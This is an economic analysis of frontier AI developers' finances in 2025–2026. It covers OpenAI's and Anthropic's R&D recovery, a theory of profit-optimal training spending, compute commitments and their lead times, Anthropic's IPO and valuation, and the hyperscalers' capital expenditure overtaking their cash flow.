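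| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue over the four months | $6 billion |
| Inference for paying and free users | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Staff, excluding R&D | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| R&D in the four months before release | $5 billion |

The estimated gross margin was about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. After other running costs, but before R&D, the estimated margin was about -5% (-30% to 10%). These figures exclude the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly owed Microsoft. Including it would have made the result a clear loss.

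To estimate the R&D cost, Sevilla and colleagues assumed that work on GPT-5 began after OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D from then until August, counting salaries and data as well as compute. Gross profit covered only $2 billion of this, so v was about 0.4. To recover all of it, GPT-5 would have needed a gross margin of more than 80%, or about ten months on sale at the same monthly profit.

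ChatGPT's free users were part of the problem, because they used almost half of OpenAI's inference compute in 2025. If OpenAI treated that compute as a marketing expense, as Anthropic does, its gross margin would rise to about 65% and its gross profit over the four months would rise to about $4 billion, which is still less than the R&D cost.

The April starting date is somewhat arbitrary. Earlier models such as o1 probably contributed to GPT-5, and some of the $5 billion will help later models. But moving the date back wouldn't necessarily change the result, because sales of models released in the added months would also count. When Sevilla and colleagues extended the period to include GPT-5.2, the R&D cost rose to over $7 billion and gross profit rose to about $4 billion by early March 2026. They thought another three months of sales might be enough to break even.

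### The same test for Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts give a very different result for 2026. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) calculates that the company's gross margin in the first half of the year would fall to 55.5% if half of R&D counted as a cost of serving customers. This implies that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on R&D in those six months. Tom's Hardware reports that R&D spending grew about fivefold in a year, so it was about $2 billion in the first half of 2025 and, if it grew steadily, about $4.4 billion in the second half.

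In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's gross profit was $13.9 billion, about three times its R&D spending in the previous six months. R&D spending was growing by a factor of about 2.2 every half-year, so v was greater than k. Gross profit also covered the R&D for the next models, and Anthropic made a small operating loss only after paying for marketing, partners' fees and administration.

If Anthropic achieved the 40% gross margin that it projected in December 2025 for that year, its gross profit in the second half of 2025 was about $1.7 billion, slightly less than the $2 billion it spent on R&D in the first half. On these rough figures, Anthropic's models began to pay for themselves only recently, when sales of coding agents rose sharply.

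### How long a model sells

GPT-5 had been on sale for about three months when Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably surpassed it. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. Software companies, by contrast, have typically sold a product for years after developing it, so OnlyCFO doubts that Anthropic's gross margin is comparable to theirs. If all of Anthropic's R&D counted as a cost of serving customers, its gross margin in the first half of 2026 would have been about 26%.

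A customer who stops using a model may have moved to its successor. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months and expects switching costs to last longer, because companies build Claude Code into their procedures for testing and releasing software. If so, the R&D for one model also brings in customers for the next, and calculating each model's return separately understates it.

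Those customers will stay only if the successor models remain competitive. thezvi takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates developing its own models. Much of its R&D spending therefore looks more like a cost of keeping its revenue than an optional investment in growth.

Amodei expects the cycle of losses to end in one of two ways. Either models become too expensive to enlarge, which leaves a large and very profitable business, or they stop improving, which leaves a one-time loss on the last model. Both endings apply to the whole industry at once, whereas a developer that stopped alone would soon fall behind. Without any R&D, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $9 billion in the first half of 2026, but it probably could not have sustained that profit for long.

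### A theory of profit-optimal training

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask how much a developer should spend on training if it wants to maximize profit. The developer chooses the number of parameters n (the adjustable numbers in a model), the number of training tokens d, and the number of tokens t that it sells. Its profit is

π = ωf(Q)t - δt² - (6nd + 2nt)/E.

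Here Q is the quality of the model and E is the number of operations that a dollar buys. The price of a token is ωf(Q) - δt, where the constants ω and δ describe the market, so the price rises with quality and falls as the developer sells more tokens. The last term is the cost of compute, based on about six operations per parameter for each training token and about two for each inference token.

Hao and Merrill measure quality as the inverse of the model's error in predicting the next token. Quality grows roughly as model size raised to the power of 0.3, if the training data grow in proportion. Doubling quality therefore takes about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, or 100 times the compute.

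The function f converts quality into what customers will pay:

f(Q) = (1 - Q^-γ)/γ, or ln Q if γ = 0.

Each customer has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them, and γ (gamma) describes how these minimums are distributed. If γ is -1, each additional unit of quality attracts the same number of customers. If γ is 0, each doubling of quality attracts the same number. If γ is above 0, the gains shrink so quickly that f never exceeds 1/γ, however good the model becomes. Hao and Merrill treat 0 as a reasonable default, though with significant uncertainty, and -1 as the most optimistic case.

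The paper derives upper bounds on how fast profit-optimal training spending can grow, using Epoch AI's estimates that price-performance improves 37% a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year.

| | γ = 0 | γ = -1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips keep improving | 4.11 times a year | 7.59 times a year |
| Chips stop improving | 3 times a year | 4.66 times a year |

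Training compute grows about fivefold a year, which exceeds every bound except 7.59. Hao and Merrill calculate that this growth would be consistent with maximum profit only if γ were about -0.77 or lower, which would mean that demand barely diminishes as quality rises.

This comparison mixes units, because the bounds apply to spending in dollars and the fivefold annual growth is in operations. With chips improving 37% a year, fivefold growth in compute requires spending to grow only about 3.6 times, which is below even the 4.11 bound. The result for stalled chips still holds, because compute and spending would then grow at the same rate. The 7.59 also seems to be an arithmetic error, since the formula gives about 8.6.

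Spending below an upper bound isn't necessarily profitable, and Hao and Merrill believe their bounds could be tightened. If inference costs are ignored, the profit function can be maximized directly. At γ = 0, the most profitable training budget is proportional to ln Q, so it rises by a similar dollar amount each year instead of multiplying. At γ = -1, it grows about 5.5-fold a year. Growth of 3.6-fold a year is optimal when γ is about -0.8, close to the published -0.77. The main conclusion therefore holds despite the mixed units. In this model, current growth in training spending maximizes profit only if customers value further improvements almost as much as earlier ones.

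### The assumptions behind the result

Most of the growth the theory allows comes from better algorithms. Without them, the upper bounds would be only 1.4 times a year at γ = 0 and 1.8 times at γ = -1.

The supply of training data matters just as much. If developers run out of data, making a model larger no longer improves it, and cheaper chips only reduce the cost of training. If the amount of data were fixed and chips improved 37% a year, the optimal training budget would fall by 27% a year.

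The theory also assumes the developer is a monopolist. Competition would lower prices, but it could also lead developers to spend more than a monopolist would, because each fears losing its customers. Hao and Merrill leave competition to future work.

The theory holds the market constants fixed, so it leaves out customers who adopt AI only some time after models can meet their needs. It also leaves out the possibility that better models speed up the development of chips and algorithms. Both effects would justify faster growth in spending. But the theory assumes that training data are free and that the developer pays nothing for staff or failed experiments, which makes training look more profitable than it is.

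### What Altman and Amodei claim about demand

Sam Altman wrote in his 2025 blog post *Three Observations* that "we see no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future." He argued that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months and that the social and economic value of intelligence rises super-exponentially. Hao and Merrill point out that Altman has a clear agenda as head of OpenAI and that his claim about value isn't well defined. But their theory also allows training spending to grow exponentially, as long as chips or algorithms keep improving exponentially and the data don't run out.

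Amodei said on Cheeky Pint that spending ten times as much on a model might raise it from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student, and that a pharmaceutical company will often consider the better model worth about ten times as much.

In the theory, this claim implies a value of γ. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute takes a year and a half, and algorithms improve at the rate above during that time. Quality then rises by a factor of about 3.2. Revenue grows roughly with the square of f, because a better model sells more tokens at a higher price, so γ has to be close to -1 for revenue to grow tenfold. If Amodei meant that the price alone would rise tenfold, γ would have to be about -2. Demand would then grow faster than quality, and γ would be outside the range that Hao and Merrill allow.

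### How much a better model adds to the budget

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar relationship as an elasticity, the percentage change in a developer's budget when the capability of its models rises by 1%. A better model brings in more money from customers or investors, which buys more compute to train an even better model.

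They have no direct estimate of this elasticity, but the growth rates they cite allow a rough one. Developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic as an outlier. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, compute accounts for about 59% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If better models cause all of the revenue growth, a tenfold increase in training compute would multiply revenue by only about 2.5, with algorithms supplying the rest of the growth. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, the factor falls to 1.9.

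With chips improving 37% a year, the larger run costs about 6.4 times as much as the one before it. The elasticity of revenue with respect to training compute is about 0.4 in this calculation, and it would have to exceed 1 for the cycle of revenue and training compute to sustain itself without other improvements. Additional compute alone therefore doesn't raise revenue enough to keep pace with its cost, and developers also depend on better algorithms and on customers who are still adopting AI.

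This estimate could be far off. Capability, adoption and prices have changed at the same time, so we can't tell from the growth rates how much revenue each caused. The true elasticity is lower if adoption caused part of the growth, but it may be higher if companies need years to make full use of a better model.

A better model's effect on a developer's whole budget is even harder to measure than its effect on revenue. Developers have largely relied on investors' money, so a promising model can increase a developer's budget before the model has brought in any sales, and a disappointing one can reduce the budget while sales are still growing. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how the cost of equity and debt changes when a developer's models improve. Revenue figures also come out infrequently.

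A model's value to its users is a poor proxy for the revenue it earns. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that measured how much money people would accept to give up AI chatbots. The estimated benefit to users was substantially larger than the chatbot companies' revenue.

### Competition, price cuts and open models

Competition can reduce the share of that value a developer collects. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), open models, which anyone can download and run, have matched expensive proprietary ones, often less than a year later. Whether this reduces the leaders' revenue depends on what customers want.

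Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model eventually becomes almost as good as the best one. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible task at an acceptable error rate. Task length has no upper limit, so the developer that spends the most on training can keep its lead. In Hao and Merrill's theory, the first engineer corresponds to a γ above 0, where customers will pay only up to a limit for quality.

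Even if a developer stays ahead, it can't charge high prices for old capabilities for long. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites Epoch AI research showing that the price of a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 50 a year, with a range of 9 to 900 depending on the task. At the median rate, GPT-5's performance at release would have cost about a quarter as much four months later. The Chinese developer DeepSeek recently charged $0.87 per million output tokens for its V4-Pro model, a 75% discount on the regular price of $3.48, according to a reader's comment on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*.

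The leading developers are also reducing their prices. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. It attributes both reductions to lower prices and greater efficiency and says it preserved its margins. But if the percentage margin stays the same, a 40% smaller bill brings in 40% less gross profit per task. Customers would have to use the model about two-thirds more for Anthropic to earn as much toward its R&D as before. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that the cost of AI will keep falling across the industry, but customers' total spending has to keep rising for AI companies to become profitable.

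High margins could still last if few companies can afford to compete. Amodei expects three to six frontier model developers, and Sevilla and colleagues note that profits are often high in markets with few sellers. Developers can also specialize, as Anthropic has done with coding.

Based on Anthropic's accounts, if competition had reduced its gross margin from 85% to 50% in the first half of 2026 without changing its revenue, its gross profit would have been about $8.1 billion. That would have covered the estimated $4.4 billion it spent on R&D in the previous six months, but not the $9.7 billion it was spending on the next models.

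## Compute contracts signed ahead of revenue and the shareholders who cover the gap

Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 covered the cost of research for its next models. But it had ordered most of the compute for serving customers and doing that research 12 to 18 months earlier, when its revenue was less than a tenth as large. Every frontier developer has to order compute ahead. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), a developer that buys too much capacity erodes its margins, while one that buys too little loses customers to rivals because it can't meet demand.

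### Why larger orders take longer

The delay grows with the size of the order. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) estimates the lead time for investments of different sizes.

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
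| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. It expected investors to pay for one expansion and see what it earned before paying for the next. If each expansion is tenfold and its results take L years to appear, investment grows by a factor of 10^(1/L) a year. That factor is 3.2 if investors wait two years, 2.2 if they wait three, and 1.7 if they wait four and a half.

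At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the total would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay that milestone until around 2035. Training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if developers moved compute from other uses to training.

This slowdown hasn't appeared yet. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, and investors have been less cautious than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI's later study of Anthropic found that much of the nearly $50 billion in debt behind one build-out was arranged before the company's revenue surged. Some builders have also been faster than usual; xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years. But most large projects still take years, and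 developers that order more compute before seeing results take a larger risk.

### Amodei on misjudging growth

Dario Amodei described this risk to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Anthropic had started the year with about $10 billion in annualized revenue and had to decide how much compute to buy for 2027. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute on that assumption and revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, there was "no hedge on earth" that could save it from bankruptcy. Growth of 5x a year, or a delay of one year, would also bankrupt it.

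Even this example understates the revenue needed, because a developer can't spend all its revenue on compute. If it spent 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, as Anthropic recently did, it would need $1.8 trillion in revenue to cover a $1 trillion compute bill.

Patel asked why Amodei didn't buy more compute, given that he expects AI systems with the abilities of "a country of geniuses" within a few years. Amodei replied that he is much less sure how quickly customers will pay for such systems. Trillions of dollars in revenue could follow one or two years later, or possibly five, though he doubts it would take that long. He also thinks extra research compute has diminishing returns. In his example, if a developer spends $50 billion of its $100 billion compute budget on training, another $20 billion would make the model only 1.4 times as large.

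Because companies must order compute before they know demand, Amodei argues that "profitability happens when you underestimated the amount of demand you were going to get", and losses happen when you overestimated it. In the same example, $50 billion of compute is used for training and another $50 billion serves customers who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If customers buy less, more of the compute goes to research and the profit shrinks. But the example leaves out staff, sales and other costs. If these took 45 cents of each dollar of revenue, as they did at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, the $50 billion profit would become a loss of $17.5 billion.

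Anthropic's results in 2026 support only part of this account. Its revenue run rate rose ninefold in ten months, close to the growth Amodei had thought too risky to plan for. This left Anthropic short of compute in the second quarter, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. Demand still exceeded supply in the third quarter, but Anthropic made an operating loss after buying $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. It would have avoided the loss if that compute had cost 12% less. Underestimating demand can therefore also cause a loss if the developer has to buy the missing compute at short notice.

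In April 2026, OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had ordered too little compute. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes a memo in which OpenAI planned 30 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and estimated that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Kim agreed and thought the extra capacity could give OpenAI much higher revenue than Anthropic's, but Anthropic still had more revenue in the third quarter.

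### Ordering for fivefold growth and getting twofold

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in revenue this year and can spend 55% of revenue on compute. It expects revenue to grow fivefold next year, to $100 billion, so it signs contracts for $55 billion of compute for that year. If revenue only doubles, to $40 billion, it has $22 billion for compute and has to find the other $33 billion elsewhere.

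The table compares this developer with one that ordered compute for twofold growth. Serving customers takes 19 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, as it did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and the rest of the compute is available for R&D.

| Compute ordered | Revenue next year | Surplus or shortfall | Compute left for R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 billion | $40 billion | None | $14 billion |
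| $22 billion | $100 billion | $33 billion surplus | $3 billion |
| $55 billion | $40 billion | $33 billion shortfall | $47 billion |
| $55 billion | $100 billion | None | $36 billion |

The two errors are equally large in dollars. A developer that orders too little has spare money but almost no compute for its next model, and it may fall behind a rival that ordered more. One that orders too much has plenty of compute for research but has to ask investors for $33 billion just after its growth has disappointed them. If its revenue keeps doubling and it signs no new contracts, its revenue will be able to support the bill about 2.3 years after the order, and its compute will hardly increase in the meantime.

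A longer lead time makes the shortfall much larger. If compute arrives n years after the order, the shortfall in that year is

cR(G^n - g^n),

where c is the share of revenue available for compute, R is revenue at the time of the order, G is the expected yearly growth factor and g the actual one. With the numbers above, the shortfall is $33 billion for a lead time of one year, $92 billion for 18 months and $231 billion for two years. The developer can reduce these amounts if it notices the error early and some of its contracts allow it to cancel.

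A developer can also rent out capacity it doesn't need, as SpaceXAI does to Anthropic. This works well when other developers are short of compute. But if customers across the industry spent less than expected, many developers would have spare capacity at the same time and rents would fall.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI plan to spend

As of September 30, 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, almost all on compute and infrastructure, according to its amended prospectus as reported in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. This figure replaces several lower ones from the preceding weeks. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶*, gave more than $600 billion, and Reuters found at least $518 billion in a confidential draft. MarketWatch calculated up to $807 billion from the first public version of the prospectus, in which Anthropic had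 redacted the total. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that these estimates aren't interchangeable, because they combine fixed obligations and possible spending differently.

The $895.4 billion is spread over almost two decades. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves about $378 billion for October 2027 to December 2030, or $116 billion a year. Anthropic expects to spend nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045, an average of about $30 billion a year.

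If Anthropic continues to spend 55% of its revenue on compute, it will need about $127 billion in revenue to pay the $69.8 billion due in the first year. Its run rate, $81 billion in October, would have to grow about 2.3 times over the year, almost exactly its pace between July and October. After that, Anthropic would need about $211 billion a year. Goldman Sachs forecasts more than twice that for 2029, $442 billion, so revenue could grow considerably more slowly than forecast and still cover the contracts signed so far.

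The $895.4 billion in contracts is only a minimum. Hindustan Times reports that it excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips and the more than $20 billion it plans to spend with AMD, because those deals don't fix a dollar amount. To keep its training compute growing at the current rate, Anthropic will have to sign contracts for much more.

OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from the $665 billion it expected earlier in the year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Some of that compute may not be under contract. The forecast is larger than Anthropic's commitments over the same period, even though OpenAI has less revenue. OpenAI has also spoken of commitments of more than $1.4 trillion for physical infrastructure over a longer, unspecified period.

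OpenAI expects to use up nearly $280 billion in cash by the end of 2030, according to a September headline on Yicai, a Chinese business site. If that figure covers the same years as the compute forecast, investors and lenders would have to supply cash equal to more than a third of OpenAI's compute spending.

### How binding the contracts are

About 80% of the $518 billion in commitments in Anthropic's draft prospectus was either non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The table combines the draft's terms with the latest amounts.

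| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Can Anthropic spend less? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in equipment leases | No, unless one side defaults |
| Google | About $121 billion | It must pay Google the difference |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | About $110 billion | It must pay Amazon the difference |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | No, unless Microsoft commits a material breach and doesn't correct it |

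Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes Anthropic's contract with Amazon, which runs until April 2036. If Anthropic used only $70 billion of Amazon's services by then, it would still owe the other $40 billion. Anthropic can end the contract early only if Amazon commits a material breach.

The SpaceX agreements are the main exception and may become Anthropic's most useful protection against slower growth. Once the minimum terms end in early 2027, canceling them would save about $37 billion a year at full capacity, more than half the amount due in the next twelve months.

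Suppliers want firm commitments because many of them, or the companies that finance their equipment, borrow against Anthropic's future payments. If they can't borrow enough, Anthropic may not get the compute it has contracted. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its partners might be unable to pay for the chips.

### The losses in the third quarter of 2026

OpenAI lost much more than Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to investor documents that the Wall Street Journal saw and Business Today reported. That excludes $2.6 billion in employee stock awards, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Including them brings the loss to $13.5 billion.

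Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, but excluding stock awards and the $2 billion donation charge, it had an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion. The adjusted figure is the closest comparison with OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss. OpenAI's figures are unaudited and the two companies may define their adjustments differently, but accounting alone cannot explain a difference this large.

OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from -150% in the second quarter to -109%, but its loss grew by $0.8 billion. The second-quarter loss of $10.1 billion implies revenue of about $6.7 billion, so revenue rose by about $3.3 billion while spending rose by about $4.1 billion, or roughly $1.25 for each additional dollar of revenue. Some of that spending was presumably for future models, whose revenue may later cover it.

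Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion for the quarter and about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, much larger than its operating loss. Most of the net loss came from convertible notes. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, so do the shares that noteholders can claim, and the company must record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. The operating loss is therefore a better guide to how much money the business needs.

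### The investors who cover the gap

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, whose headline uses Singapore dollars, reports that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. Amazon will invest $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or achieves artificial general intelligence. The remaining $87 billion of the round would cover two years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate.

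OpenAI began looking for more money within months. It first sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but cut its target as AI stocks fell, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Investors worried about infrastructure spending and about new obstacles to data-center construction after the US midterm elections. By November 12, the round had reached $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

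That valuation was still 47% higher than in March and 11% below the original target. The amount raised was about half what OpenAI had wanted and would cover about four months of losses at the third-quarter rate. Bloomberg's sources expected the round to reach at most $20 billion.

A high valuation lets a developer cover these losses with less dilution of existing shareholders. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI can raise $15 billion by selling about 1.2% of the company, whereas at $300 billion it would have to sell 5%. But a developer also needs enough buyers at its valuation, and OpenAI's latest round suggests that buyers can become scarce before the valuation falls far.

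Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day*. The banks then used their option to buy additional shares, which brought the offering to $93.5 billion. A simultaneous private placement, open to suppliers such as Google, brought the total to over $100 billion.

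This money gives Anthropic considerable protection against slower growth. The company already held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If its revenue stayed at October's run rate of $81 billion, with 55% still available for compute, and it signed no new contracts, it would be about $25 billion short in the year to September 2027 and about $72 billion short each year after that. Its cash and the new money would last until roughly the summer of 2030.

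This estimate is rough because it assumes payments are spread evenly after the first year and leaves out debt repayments and interest. Anthropic could also last longer by canceling the SpaceX agreements. But without new contracts it would probably fall behind in training compute, and its current revenue depends on releasing competitive models. The listing therefore helps Anthropic pay its existing bills much more than it helps Anthropic pay for the next tenfold increase in training compute.

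Shareholders are also diluted when a company issues new shares, meaning that their existing shares represent a smaller stake. Anthropic has set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new employee plan, compared with about 18 billion shares implied by its valuation at the offer price. It may also pay part of its Broadcom leases with up to $42 billion in convertible notes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. If revenue misses agreed targets, Broadcom can convert these notes into shares at a discount, which would further dilute existing shareholders.

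### What a valuation implies about future profit

An investor who pays V for a company and wants a yearly return of r needs the company to be worth V(1 + r)^n after n years. If investors at that time pay M times annual profit for it, its profit has to be

P = V(1 + r)^n / M.

With V at $1.5 trillion and a 10% annual return, Anthropic would have to be worth about $3.5 trillion in 2035. Its annual after-tax profit would have to be about $141 billion if investors then pay 25 times profit, or $236 billion if they pay 15 times. Both figures hold only if Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no more shares. If the number of shares grew 3% a year, the required profit would be 30% higher.

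In a more skeptical calculation reported by 吕, the research firm New Constructs estimates that Anthropic would need $358 billion in after-tax operating profit and $3.6 trillion in revenue in 2035 to support a $2 trillion valuation. The profit would be twice Nvidia's over the past twelve months, and the revenue would be 1.4 times that of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle combined. In its low case, New Constructs values Anthropic at about $144 billion, roughly four times its revenue over the past year.

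Anthropic listed at a lower price than New Constructs assumed. Scaling the estimate down to a $1.5 trillion valuation gives a required profit of about $269 billion and revenue of $2.7 trillion. If shareholders earn 10% a year, the company would be worth about 13 times its profit in 2035. Investors seeking the same return would pay that multiple for a company that paid out all its profit and grew that profit by only 2.4% a year from then on.

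The profit margin matters even more. New Constructs' figures imply that Anthropic would keep only about 10% of its revenue as profit. At a 25% margin, earning the same $269 billion in profit would take about $1.1 trillion in revenue. If Anthropic reached the $600 billion in revenue that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2030, its revenue would then have to grow 12% a year until 2035 at a 25% margin, or 35% a year at a 10% margin.

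Optimists expect higher margins. Amodei told Patel that AI will resemble cloud computing, where high entry costs leave three or four large providers, all profitable. He thinks AI models differ more than cloud services do, so price competition should be weaker. He also finds it hard to imagine that AI revenue won't reach trillions of dollars before 2030. Xie Siyuan, an investor quoted by 吕, argues that the leading developers would quickly show profits if they all stopped spending on larger models.

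Current losses don't rule out large profits later, but to earn them, all developers would have to stop paying for new models at the same time. Patel doubted that any of them could stop, because margins depend on staying ahead of the alternatives. Amodei disagreed, arguing that a market with few sellers can remain profitable.

### Trading since the listing

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. They then fell in a broader sell-off of technology stocks. On November 24, they closed at $81.91, below the offer price for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. That close was 27% below the opening price but still valued Anthropic at nearly $1.5 trillion.

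Four trading days are weak evidence of the company's prospects. Facebook's shares fell below their offer price even sooner, on their second trading day in 2012, and it later became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Some of the selling may also have been due more to how Anthropic sold its shares. It raised the price and size of the offering shortly beforehand, and the banks used their option to buy extra shares so early that they could no longer use it to support the price.

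Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion still requires rapid growth. It is about 40 times the company's revenue over the past twelve months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, and about 19 times its October run rate. OpenAI has much larger losses, yet its latest round valued it at about 25 times its September run rate. OpenAI's way of counting cloud sales makes its revenue look smaller, which raises this multiple.

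A lower share price doesn't affect the money Anthropic has already raised, but it means the company must sell a larger share of itself to raise more. Raising another $80 billion would require selling about 5.4% of the company at the November 24 price, compared with 4% at the opening price. OpenAI is more exposed to a weak market because it still needs outside money to cover its losses. It can't count on Amazon's $35 billion until it either lists, which it doesn't plan to do before 2027, or achieves artificial general intelligence.

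## Cash flow, bonds and share sales at the large cloud companies

The five hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) buy most of the chips that frontier developers use. If these companies can't pay for more chips and data centers, developers will have trouble finding them elsewhere, no matter how much revenue the developers expect.

Until recently, the five paid for almost everything with profits from older businesses such as advertising, software and online retail. Their capital expenditure rose from $95 billion in fiscal 2020 to about $490 billion in the twelve months to May 2026, according to FactSet (2026). Short-lived processors and servers make up about 60% of this year's spending, up from 43% in 2022.

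### When spending overtook cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the five companies' capital expenditure with their operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before any investment. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. Epoch took both figures from the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and fitted a constant growth rate to each combined total from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026.

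Epoch counted only cash payments for property and equipment. It left out finance leases, which let a company use an asset now and pay for it over several years, and data centers that other companies own and borrow against. The comparison shows when the five companies run short of cash, but it understates how much capacity they are adding.

Epoch called the result a simple extrapolation, not a forecast. The crossing fell between the second and fourth quarters, depending on the starting date used to fit the cash-flow trend, and a seasonal adjustment delayed it by about a quarter. Epoch didn't model whether AI investment would make cash flow grow faster.

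The crossing happened when expected. The table's third-quarter figures come from 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), Murugaboopathy's *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (2026), Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Oracle's quarter ran from June to August. Operating cash flow for Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle is the sum of the other two figures.

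| Company | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | $18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | -$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Oracle | $23.1 billion | $28.5 billion | -$5.4 billion | Before June 2026 |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | -$9.1 billion | First quarter of 2027 |
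| Amazon | $42.4 billion | $75.9 billion | -$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
| All five | $198.6 billion | $230.1 billion | -$31.5 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |

Capital expenditure exceeded operating cash flow by 16%. New finance leases at Microsoft and Amazon would add almost $9 billion to the gap. Over the first nine months of 2026, the five companies' operating cash flow fell $14 billion short of their capital expenditure, the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011, according to Murugaboopathy. Capital expenditure had doubled in a year and operating cash flow had risen 29%, both faster than Epoch's trends.

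Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative two quarters ahead of its own trend, and Meta's turned negative a year ahead of its trend. A $5.2 billion EU fine and the TPU chips Alphabet was stocking for sale caused part of its deficit. Without the fine, its free cash flow would still have been about -$3.9 billion.

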